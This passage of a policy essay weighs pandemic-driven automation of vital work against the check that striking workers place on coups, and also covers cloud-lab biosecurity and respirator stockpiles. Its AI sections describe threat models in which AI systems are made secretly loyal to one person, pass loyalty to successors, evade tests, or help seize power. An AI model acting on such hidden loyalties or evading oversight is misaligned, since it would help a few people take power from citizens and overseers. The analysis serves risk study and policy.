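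German workers did not repeat the strike when Hitler took power in 1933. Schneider thinks it was unrealistic to expect them to, because mass unemployment and political crisis had weakened the unions, the labour movement had split, and many people had lost hope. Hitler's party had also learned from failed coups to undermine democracy from within. That probably made a strike harder to call, because no single event, such as soldiers marching in, showed everyone that it was time to stop work.

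### Belfast, 1974

In 1974, power workers helped bring down a lawful government, Northern Ireland's Executive, in which Protestant unionists and Catholic nationalists had shared power since January. Many Protestants objected to a planned Council of Ireland, which would give the Irish Republic a say in how the region was run. On 14 May the elected Assembly rejected a motion against these arrangements by 44 votes to 28. That evening a little-known group, the Ulster Workers' Council, announced a general strike, according to Melaugh's chronology in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*.

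The next morning, most people went to work as usual. Only about a dozen people had attended the Council's meeting the Saturday before. Anderson (1994), in *Fourteen May Days*, writes that the Council had organised almost nothing and succeeded only in the power stations, where workers had cut supply to 60% by lunchtime. Industry used less than a third of Northern Ireland's electricity, so a cut of 40% was bound to affect homes, farms or hospitals as well. Factories without power sent their staff home. Protestant paramilitaries put up roadblocks and frightened other people into leaving work, which is why Anderson calls the early stoppage a lock-out rather than a strike.

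By 20 May, electricity generation had fallen to about a third of normal. Ministers had already heard that the army could not run the power stations on its own. When soldiers took over fuel supplies a week later, they ran into technical problems at the refineries. For the first few hours they moved less oil than the strikers had been letting through, according to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), a socialist account of the strike.

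The power workers then threatened a total blackout. Time's *The Protestants Strike for Power* reported that this would have stopped the pumps at every water and sewage plant. The Executive fell on 28 May, and Northern Ireland did not get another power-sharing government until 1999.

Some power workers had wanted to keep working, and about 40% of the staff at Coolkeeragh power station, near Derry, were turning up. But Phoenix, in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, reports that the minister responsible for electricity had been warned that the much more important station at Ballylumford would close completely if the Coolkeeragh staff were allowed to work.

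The strike succeeded partly because many Protestants supported it and the British government responded badly. Melaugh notes that most other loyalist political strikes failed or achieved little. Control of electricity was therefore very useful to the strikers, but probably would not have been enough without public support.

### Which workers have the most power to stop a coup?

The table compares what different groups did in the two strikes. The last column is a judgement about an automation programme designed for a pandemic lasting several months.

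| Group | Berlin, 1920 | Belfast, 1974 | Would pandemic automation replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and water workers | Supplies failed across the city | Cut generation to about a third | Some, starting in control rooms |
| Transport and fuel workers | Stopped trains, trams and buses | Cut petrol supplies | Some drivers and loaders |
| Soldiers | Some staged the coup and others let it happen | Could not run power stations alone | No |
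| Officials and managers | Most refused to obey Kapp | Many managers opposed the strike but couldn't end it | Few, though offices may automate anyway |

Soldiers matter most at the start of a coup. Forethought says there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Power workers and lorry drivers did not prevent these coups. Some may have supported the plotters, and others may have been too frightened or badly organised to strike. The two strikes described here are famous because they worked, so they make infrastructure workers look more powerful than they usually are.

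The effect of a strike also depends on how it hurts the people in charge. The Executive gave way when it faced the loss of running water in homes and hospitals. A ruler who cared less about the public, and who had generators and a private water supply, could have held out longer. This is a serious weakness in the safeguard, because cutting off essential services puts the most pressure on governments that care about their citizens.

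Kapp had little sympathy for the strikers but still lost power within days, largely because a government can't do much without telephones, railways, officials or money for its troops. Workers who provide services a government needs to operate may therefore have more leverage against a ruthless ruler than those who supply the public. Telecommunications technicians provide such services, and a pandemic planner would want to automate some of their work. Farm and food workers mostly supply the public.

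The engineers who build AI may have more power than any of these groups to stop its misuse, because they could notice a plot before it began. Preparing for a pandemic doesn't require replacing these engineers, but their employers have other reasons to replace them.

### Could AI replace the people a coup needs?

Forethought's report considers AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. Such AI could help a small group seize power in several ways.

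A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only one person. The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army might eventually buy some of these systems without knowing about it. A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack into other people's military robots.

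Once in power, the group would still need the country to function. Today a general strike could prevent that, as one did in 1920. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work if AI could replace the strikers, and that the new rulers could then replace their own supporters too.

Pandemic-resilient automation would mainly affect strikes by infrastructure workers, the last line of defence. Suppose soldiers and officials stop 80% of attempted coups, and strikes defeat half of the rest (both figures are invented). One attempt in ten would then succeed, or two in ten if automation made strikes useless.

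Now suppose AI has already replaced the soldiers and officials, so that they stop no coups. Five attempts in ten would succeed if strikes still defeated half of them, and all ten would succeed if automating infrastructure made strikes useless. That automation would therefore add five times as many successful coups as in the earlier case. The difference would be smaller if strikes were less effective against a ruler with a robot army, as they might well be. Still, the order of automation matters, because a country that had kept people in its army and civil service could automate its waterworks at much less political risk than one that had not.

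Pandemics could also weaken the other defences. Forethought expects that heads of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly during a pandemic, with little oversight from the public or the rest of the government. It would be easier to hide loyalty to one leader in a system that nobody had time to inspect.

General-purpose robots carry a further risk because they might be switched to military work. Forethought argues that if a group of robots could make that switch quickly, they should come under the same kind of rules as military robots. Kapp's supporters took the centre of Berlin with about 5,000 soldiers. A utility that bought several thousand robots to repair its network might therefore own enough of them to help carry out a coup, if they could be retrained to guard buildings or break up crowds.

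### Could workers still refuse?

Many countries restrict or ban strikes in essential services. Such a ban gives a lawful government some protection against another strike like that of 1974, but it would also give a usurper a legal excuse to arrest strikers. In either case, the ban is unlikely to decide whether workers strike. Strikers stayed out even though Kapp threatened to have them shot. A ban may deter people striking over pay more than people who think a ruler has no right to give orders.

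Workers can also disrupt services without striking. The University of Glasgow's *Energy in History* describes how British power workers around 1970 could cause rolling blackouts by refusing overtime and working strictly to the rules. A law that forces people to come to work can't easily make them do more than their contracts require.

Whether someone else can do the job seems to matter more. In December 1949, 1,300 manual workers walked out of three London power stations without notice, in breach of their contracts. According to Papers Past's *Servicemen Take Over London Power Stations; Men on Strike*, the government sent in soldiers and sailors the same night. Draughtsmen, accountants and technicians volunteered to keep the stations going until the servicemen arrived. The strikers' unions did not support the walkout, and the strikers did not try to keep the servicemen out.

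Automation could give every government a way to replace striking workers, which the government had in London in 1949 but lacked in Belfast in 1974. Remote operation would do this only in part, because its human operators could still log off, but it could make a partial strike much weaker.

Suppose 100 power stations have ten operators each and need at least eight to run, and that 40% of operators are willing to work during a strike, as at Coolkeeragh. If everyone had to work on site and decided independently, only about one station in 100 would have enough staff. If any operator could run any station from home, the 400 willing operators could run 50 stations. The actual gain would be smaller, because operators need to know the particular plant and someone still has to repair it and bring the fuel.

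Working from home would also change how workers put pressure on each other. Anderson describes how activists at Belfast's shipyard gathered a lunchtime crowd and asked whether it opposed the government's agreement with Dublin. When the crowd said it did, they told everyone they were now on strike. Rumours that paramilitaries would burn any cars left in the yard helped to clear it. Remote operators would have been harder to round up or trap behind a roadblock, but they would also find it harder to organise against a coup, especially if the plotters controlled the telephone network or could cancel the operators' passwords.

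Remote operation could therefore have helped either the Executive in 1974 or Kapp in 1920. Its effect depends on who controls access to the system and how many operators must agree before anyone can lock out the rest.

### Can votes, law and ownership do the same job?

People might lose this kind of power without any coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without them. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to provide schools and political rights. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, which is where most people get the money they spend.

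If AI did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which fund themselves from sources such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

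Pandemic automation would do little to weaken this restraint, because the argument is about human labour as a whole. Even the 14 million jobs in Mulhall and colleagues' minimal economy are less than a tenth of American employment, and most plans would automate only some of them. AI that replaced office workers would have a much larger effect.

The argument itself is also open to a good objection. Retired people can't strike, yet many countries give them pensions and medical care because they vote and the law protects their property. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil in 1969. Citizens could have an income without working if they owned shares in automated industries or if a government distributed the profits.

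Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich in this way, but think they would still lose influence, because AI systems would make more of the decisions and elections would have less effect. They also argue that a government that didn't need its citizens would lose less by taking away their rights. On this view, pensioners are safe partly because they live among workers, soldiers and officials whom the government does need.

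The Kapp Putsch of 1920 supports this view. Germany had elections, a constitution and property rights, but these could not stop the Ehrhardt Brigade from taking Berlin while the soldiers there stood aside. The elected government survived because millions of people refused to work for its replacement. Elections and laws can work without strikes in ordinary times, but in a crisis they depend on people who will refuse unlawful orders.

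An AI might itself refuse to help people misuse it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidelines for its AI model Claude, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. According to a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law, having several independent groups test whether it does, and dividing control of military AI among many people. But written rules depend on training to make the AI follow them, and Forethought worries that an AI with secret loyalties could pass such tests while serving someone else.

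An AI that reliably followed the law might have done better than the power workers in both strikes, by refusing to work for Kapp and by keeping the electricity on in Belfast. Hitler's lawful appointment as chancellor in 1933 is a harder case. Forethought admits it isn't obvious what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. An AI that obeyed whoever held office would have kept working for Hitler, but one that could decide for itself that a lawful government had become illegitimate would have the same power over elected governments that the Ulster strikers had.

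## Do automated laboratories make biological misuse easier?

Automated laboratories could make biological misuse easier, mainly by doing physical work that untrained people do badly. How much easier depends on whether the companies that run them screen customers and orders. Laboratory staff can report what they see or refuse to help, as German officials refused Kapp's orders during the 1920 putsch, and automation leaves fewer staff who can do so.

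Laboratories belong in a pandemic plan because testing, vaccine research and drug production must continue when it is dangerous for staff to share a room. At the doubling time of 3.43 days that Patel and colleagues assumed, infections would roughly quadruple during each week of delay.

Ireland (2022), in *What are Cloud Labs?*, writes that the appeal of laboratories people can hire and control remotely became obvious early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Guardian reported that the disruption also led specialist facilities such as Diamond Light Source, a British particle accelerator, to develop remote operation.

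Much of this automation carries little risk of misuse. A machine that runs the same diagnostic test all day keeps staff away from infected samples and is of little use for anything else. But vaccine research needs flexible laboratories that accept many kinds of request, because researchers don't know in advance which experiments they will need. That flexibility could also help someone with bad intentions.

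### What automated laboratories can do

OpenAI describes a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software, while robots carry out the experiments and return the data. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) reports that the first ones appeared in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. There still seemed to be few in 2025.

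OpenAI's model GPT-5 ran experiments for six months in the Boston cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to find a cheaper way to make a harmless test protein (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

Over six rounds the robots tested 29,527 different mixtures, or about 160 a day, although OpenAI announced a total above 36,000. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best earlier result.

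People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. When the robots dispensed some liquids unevenly, staff changed the liquids. They also improved two of the main ingredients partway through, so not all of the saving was due to GPT-5.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, goes further in one respect, because its AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, kept it stocked, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. Someone requesting an experiment may therefore need less expertise, but the laboratory still depends on people who have it. Its demonstrations did not involve work on cells or animals.

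AI agents are also fairly poor at deciding which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, but not the laboratory's decisions. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. Because the criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, an agent could lose marks for a different but equally good idea. One-sentence hints also showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they weren't using, so better models or instructions might raise the scores quickly.

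### Skilled hands and watchful colleagues

Laboratory work usually requires tacit knowledge as well as written instructions. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Many people regard the need for it as the main reason someone without training could not make a biological weapon.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, argue that this barrier is weaker than it looks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They base these estimates on their own laboratory experience, not on an experiment.

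AI may be able to supply some of the judgement that takes years to learn. Richard Moulange, who works on biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours about a SecureBio test of virology troubleshooting. Experts scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. The test can't measure skill at manual work, which robots might take over.

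Co-workers are another obstacle to misuse. People who share a laboratory see what their neighbours are working on, and a supervisor may ask what an unfamiliar experiment is for. Someone who orders experiments through a website may never meet anybody who would ask. Brockmann and colleagues warn that people seeking biological weapons might use a laboratory for hire because they lack equipment or want to hide their work, but add that this would usually help with only some of the steps. Nobody knows how often co-workers prevent misuse today.

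It isn't clear that lack of skill prevents most attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to show what stops people.

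Even if few trained people want to do harm, spreading the ability more widely could matter a great deal. Suppose one person in a million would cause a pandemic if they could (an invented figure). 100,000 trained biologists would probably include nobody like that, but 100 million people would include about 100.

### Does AI help novices with laboratory work?

Two studies from February 2026 seem to give opposite answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. 76 participants could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading AI models with some safeguards switched off.

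Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did get further. More people in that group than in the group without AI completed each stage, for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

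Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect, but all their tasks could be done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study recruited 57 novices, 47 of them with a background in science or engineering, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have.

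The results probably differ because of the tasks, not the choice of AI models, since both studies used similar ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a correct answer completed the task. Hong and colleagues' participants had to work out what to ask, notice when the reply was wrong, and do the work by hand, often over several days. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

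But poor manual skill was not the only problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND researchers re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle.

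However, many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones. Only 29 people went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the physical work might have been as high as 41%. These 29 may also have been more careful workers, so the others might have done worse even with a good plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit. The improvement in advice isn't enough to predict how much larger, because novices would still have to ask for the advice, understand it and carry it out.

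### What would robots change?

None of the novices in these studies had robots to do the physical work, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to AI combined with laboratory automation tools. A cloud laboratory could turn part of a physical task into a computer task, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped novices a great deal with computer tasks. Automated laboratories may therefore help novices more than AI advice alone does, although neither study tested this.

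For now the effect is probably limited. Transformer reports that many bioengineering tasks are still too complex to automate from start to finish. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that the machines also need looking after.

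As the robots improve, screening would have to improve with them. Suppose a novice working alone has a 10% chance of doing the physical work correctly and a 50% chance of being caught first, so that 5% of attempts succeed. If an automated laboratory raised the chance of doing the work correctly to 60%, it would have to catch about 92% of such customers to keep successful attempts at 5%. (All these figures are invented.)

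An expert with a private laboratory gains much less from robots than a novice does, and has little reason to use a service that keeps records. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. Against skilled attackers, policing cloud laboratories would matter less than controlling materials, because material controls apply wherever the work takes place.

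### Are automated laboratories easier to police?

A scientist at a private bench decides what to write down, whereas at Ginkgo, software recorded details such as instrument settings, ingredient batch numbers and liquid-handling errors. GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries explaining its reasoning. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty called her first sight of one "the really wild moment" (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*).

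Records like these could help investigators trace misuse, and companies could search them for suspicious patterns across thousands of experiments, far more than a supervisor walking round a laboratory could check. An automated laboratory can also refuse an order before any work begins, whereas someone with their own equipment doesn't need anyone's approval.

However, the checks these laboratories describe mostly catch mistakes. Ginkgo's software rejected experiments that the robots could not perform, and AutoDNA simulates its instructions before running them. A dangerous but technically sound experiment could pass both checks.

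James Zou, in a commentary that Turner quotes, calls for screening experiments before they are run. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, accepts that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments. Turner adds that evaluators should test whether the screening detects risky requests.

Examining each step of an experiment separately may not be enough, since steps that look harmless can add up to something dangerous. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026), presented at a hackathon in April, describes a proof-of-concept prototype that examines the planned experiment as a whole. Even a good version would screen only the work that one company had agreed to do.

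Checking customers avoids some of these difficulties. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of identity checks for users of biological AI tools, modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. They argue that filtering requests by content works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. Cloud laboratories could use the same approach, but they would also need to know which person was responsible for an AI agent's order.

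Current checks on customers are limited, and Brockmann and colleagues doubt these checks would deter a motivated person who could hide their identity and intentions. Export controls are another possible safeguard. The 43 members of the Australia Group coordinate controls on materials, equipment and technology that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But it can be unclear how these rules apply when a customer abroad uses a laboratory remotely and may receive only data.

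Screening orders for synthetic DNA would cover private benches as well as automated laboratories. Many companies already screen orders, but US law did not require them to in early 2026. President Biden had ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump rescinded that order and issued another that would have covered more buyers, but the deadline for the new rules passed without any being issued.

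Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to require screening. In June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026).

Microsoft researchers showed that screening software can miss dangerous orders, in work that Moulange described to 80,000 Hours. DNA synthesis companies therefore need to check buyers as well as sequences. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) mentions efforts by the researchers Tessa Alexanian and Sarah Carter to turn official guidance on such checks into practical tools.

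Customer checks would be easiest to introduce before a pandemic. During one, governments would want vaccine research to move as fast as possible and might tell a laboratory to stop investigating new customers. A laboratory that had already approved the main research groups could run their experiments immediately and keep the slower checks for everyone else.

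## Can vital workers be protected instead of replaced?

Even with fast laboratories, a vaccine would take months, and vital workers would have to stay healthy and keep working until then. Governments could replace some of them with machines or protect them from infection. Protection would keep services running while leaving AI systems as dependent on people as before.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), explained the "four pillars" plan to 80,000 Hours in 2025. The pillars are:

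- **Protective equipment:** mainly respirators for people who have to leave home.
- **Protected buildings:** clean air and surfaces in the places where people take their respirators off.
- **Detection:** monitoring that can pick up any pathogen, including one nobody has seen before.
- **Medical countermeasures:** vaccines and drugs, which would eventually end the emergency.

Protective equipment, safer buildings and detection provide time to get vaccines and drugs ready. They don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming, because any pathogen has to enter the body to do harm. Snyder-Beattie considers the lungs the weakest point, since their surface area is about 10,000 times that of the eyes.

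Workers won't know to wear respirators against a new pathogen until someone detects it. The plan aims to do so at least a month before most of the world has been infected. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about a thousandfold in that month, so monitors would have to detect the pathogen when only about 0.1% of people had been infected.

### How much does a respirator protect?

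A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. At a factor of 100, the wearer breathes in 1% of the particles. If an infected person also wears one, and it filters the air they breathe out, only 1% of their particles reach the room and only 1% of those get through the other person's respirator, which gives a combined factor of 10,000.

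Snyder-Beattie thinks even measles couldn't spread against a factor of 10,000, because a person can breathe out only so many particles. But some elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters, have a valve that lets breath out unfiltered. If both people wore those, the factor would be closer to 100.

The table gives rough figures from Snyder-Beattie's plan.

| Type | Price | Daily cost if used for six months | Protection factor |
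|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | Below 10 |
| Disposable N95 | 50 cents to $1 | 25–50 cents | 10–100 |
| Elastomeric respirator | $20–80 | 10–50 cents | 100–1,000 or more |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that blows in filtered air | $600–2,500 | $5–15 | About 10,000 |

US workplace rules are much more cautious, assigning elastomeric half-masks a protection factor of only 10, the same as an N95. Regulators mean this as a level employers can rely on, so many wearers probably do better. Two respirators with a factor of 10 would still cut exposure a hundredfold, but that leaves far less room for mistakes than a 10,000-fold cut.

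Taking the respirator off matters even more. Suppose someone wears one with a factor of 100 for an eight-hour shift but removes it for half an hour to eat in equally contaminated air. Over the shift, they breathe in about one fourteenth of the particles that an unprotected person would, instead of one hundredth, and most of that exposure happens while they eat.

### What would enough respirators cost?

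Buying 40 million elastomeric respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The plan also has a cheaper target of 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers could cut the price to $10 by using food-grade silicone instead of medical-grade, fitting one filter instead of two, and making far more of them. Current tests suggest that the respirators last 20 years in storage. If so, even the $2 billion stockpile would cost $100 million a year.

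Existing supplies are much smaller. Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many sufficiently protective respirators the United States would need in the first three months of an extreme pandemic, and how many it could find.

| Respirators | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by all vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| Held in national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
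| Obtainable quickly from all sources | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |

The country could therefore quickly find about a fifth of what it needs. Even the highest estimate of supply is below the lowest estimate of need, so the shortage is probably real, although many of the inputs are rough. For example, manufacturers keep their production figures confidential, so Mulhall and colleagues had to work from market reports.

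About 4.8 million of the obtainable respirators are elastomerics in private workplaces, so officials would need a quick way to find them and move them to vital workers. The workers who make and deliver new respirators would need only about 270,000 themselves, and national stockpiles hold roughly 440,000, so the factories could probably keep running. Other vital workers might have to wait months for the new respirators.

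Governments seem to have made little progress on protecting vital workers in 2026. The US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response manages the national stockpile. According to its *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), states, localities and tribes should be the first source of commercially available supplies, while the national stockpile concentrates on specialised medicines and equipment. Under this division, states would probably be responsible for respirators, but there is no dedicated federal funding for state stockpiles.

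In November, ASPR (2026) urged companies that make medicines to plan for workers being unable to reach a plant, for instance by arranging production elsewhere. That makes sense for a hurricane, but a pandemic could keep workers away from both plants at once.

Stockpiles also need looking after. *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (2026), published in October by the Canadian government's auditor, found that the country's public health agency had not managed its emergency stockpiles effectively, according to Smith's summary in *Poor oversight and vague outlines* (2026). Smith also linked to a newspaper report about expired protective equipment. The government accepted the audit's recommendations, according to NetNewsLedger's *Auditor General Finds Costly Failures in Canadian Emergency Medical Stockpile* (2026). Respirators that last 20 years would make stockpiles easier to manage, but someone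 would still have to check them and know where to send them.

Philanthropists might move faster. Coefficient Giving funds ProEquip, a group working towards a stockpile for essential workers in the United States. Nobody appears to have announced a stockpile near 30 million.

### Cleaner air

Workers can't wear respirators while they eat or sleep, so they also need rooms with clean air. Mulhall and colleagues think safe workplaces would need at least ten times as much clean air per person as the current best-practice standards provide, because engineers designed those standards for diseases like COVID-19.

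Ventilation systems can't usually deliver that much, since their fans and ducts limit the flow. *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience* (Ng, Scott and colleagues, 2025) models filters that stand in the room instead, including Corsi-Rosenthal boxes, which people make by taping air filters to an ordinary fan. Equipping critical infrastructure worldwide would take about five years, although North America and northern and eastern Europe could nearly finish in one.

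Even a one-year effort would be too slow if it began after the outbreak. In the RAND model by Patel and colleagues, half of all vital workers were infected by day 79. Improvised filters could protect some workplaces by then, but most would need equipment already on site.

Germicidal ultraviolet light is another option. Some lamps shine only above people's heads. Others produce far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that can also reduce infection between people standing close together. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* called far-UVC potentially the most effective of these measures, but said it was too expensive to install widely and lacked long-term safety data. It estimated that mass deployment of better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would cut the transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%. Someone who would otherwise have infected 15 people would still infect about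 five, so these measures would have to be combined with respirators or isolation.

Snyder-Beattie suggests triethylene glycol vapour for emergencies. Gas companies already use the chemical to process natural gas, and the United States makes enough to treat all its industrial floor space continuously. Studies in the 1940s found that the vapour reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of up to about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of about 30 in real buildings, because fresh air carries the vapour away. People could spread it with household humidifiers, but nobody has worked out how to distribute the chemical in an emergency, and the effects of breathing it for months need more study.

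### Living at work

Workers who live on site can't catch the disease from their families or on the way to work. When crews lived on site during COVID-19, some employers had a second team quarantine at home before it replaced the first. IFP's *How to maintain food supplies in future pandemics* says that some utilities' preparations may have been excessive for COVID-19 but were still worth having, and advises others to consider similar ones.

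Having workers live on site works best for small crews. Suppose 1% of people are infected without knowing it, and a crew moves in without tests or quarantine. The chance that at least one member is infected is about 18% for a crew of 20 and 63% for a crew of 100. Control rooms are therefore good candidates, especially as their operators are hard to replace. A large meat plant would need far more beds and much stricter quarantine.

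Large sites have other problems. In China, the lockdown of an iPhone factory with about 200,000 employees led to protests. Migrant farm workers in crowded on-site housing had more infections and more preventable deaths during COVID-19. Mulhall and colleagues recommend generous pay, high-quality housing and protection against exploitation.

Another reason to keep such housing voluntary is that people who can't leave a site are easier to threaten or cut off from outside news, so they may find it harder to refuse orders from an AI or a usurper. Forced confinement could keep services running but weaken workers' ability to refuse, which is the safeguard that makes protecting them preferable to automating their jobs.

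### Where might protection fail?

Protection would be much harder if the environment were contaminated. Biologists worry particularly about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise them, and they could persist in soil and dust. People could then breathe them in even while working alone, and only their own respirators would filter them out. The combined factor of 10,000 would therefore fall to 100. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that 100 would be enough, but workers might need better respirators, and everyone would need cleaner air at home.

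The plan could fail even if the equipment works, because workers may be too afraid to come in. Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear respirators carefully when infection could mean death. But the same danger gives them a reason to stay at home, and nobody will have tested the respirators against the new disease. Workers might trust the respirators more if they had already practised with them. Some may still have to stay at home to look after a sick child.

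Fit is a smaller problem. The model that Snyder-Beattie showed 80,000 Hours fits about 90% of faces at the first attempt, but in a workforce of 30 million, that leaves 3 million people who need a different size or some help. Beards can also break the seal.

A long emergency would strain both the equipment and workers' patience. The filters last six months, longer than the 130 days Patel and colleagues allowed for a vaccine. But the respirator collects moisture and makes talking harder, which matters in a control room. If there were no working vaccine for several years, workers would need new filters and somewhere safe to live, and more of them might give up.

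Automation is most useful where protection works badly. Suppose a pandemic would remove 60% of unprotected workers but only 5% of protected ones, and a government automates half of all vital jobs. Without protection, automation prevents the loss of 30% of the workforce. With protection, it prevents the loss of only 2.5%. (These figures are invented.)

The case for automation is strongest when the environment is contaminated, when the emergency lasts a very long time, or in workplaces such as control rooms and crowded food plants, where people can't keep apart or may struggle to keep their respirators on.

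### How does the cost compare with automation?

The US Smart Grid Investment Grant programme, which Congress funded in 2009, gives some idea of what automation costs. The federal government provided about $3.4 billion, and contributions from utilities and others brought the total to about $8 billion. Over roughly five years, utilities installed more than 15 million smart meters, which don't need a person to visit and read them. They also automated equipment on about 6,500 local circuits, some of which could reroute power around a fault, though repair crews still had to fix it.

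The same $8 billion would buy 160 million respirators at $50 each, several times as many as vital workers need. Respirators would also protect people in every sector, while the programme automated only part of one sector. Forethought assumed that a general-purpose robot costs $100,000, so the plan's $500 million for 30 million respirators would buy only 5,000 robots.

Respirators should also be quicker. Under Snyder-Beattie's plan, the United States would have enough by the end of 2027, but only with a concerted effort that governments have yet to make. Filters and on-site housing would add to the cost, and nobody seems to have published a total for all these measures.

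The comparison leaves out the benefits of automation outside emergencies. Smart meters and automatic switches save labour and shorten power cuts every year, whereas a stockpiled respirator is useful only in an emergency. Utilities therefore have reasons to keep automating even if every vital worker has a respirator.

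## Can infrastructure be automated while people keep control?

Utilities will probably keep automating, but people can probably keep control if most of the machines they buy can do little beyond their own job and trained staff can still run the service without them. The second condition is harder to meet, because a pandemic may keep those staff from working just when they have to take over.

### Limits on robots

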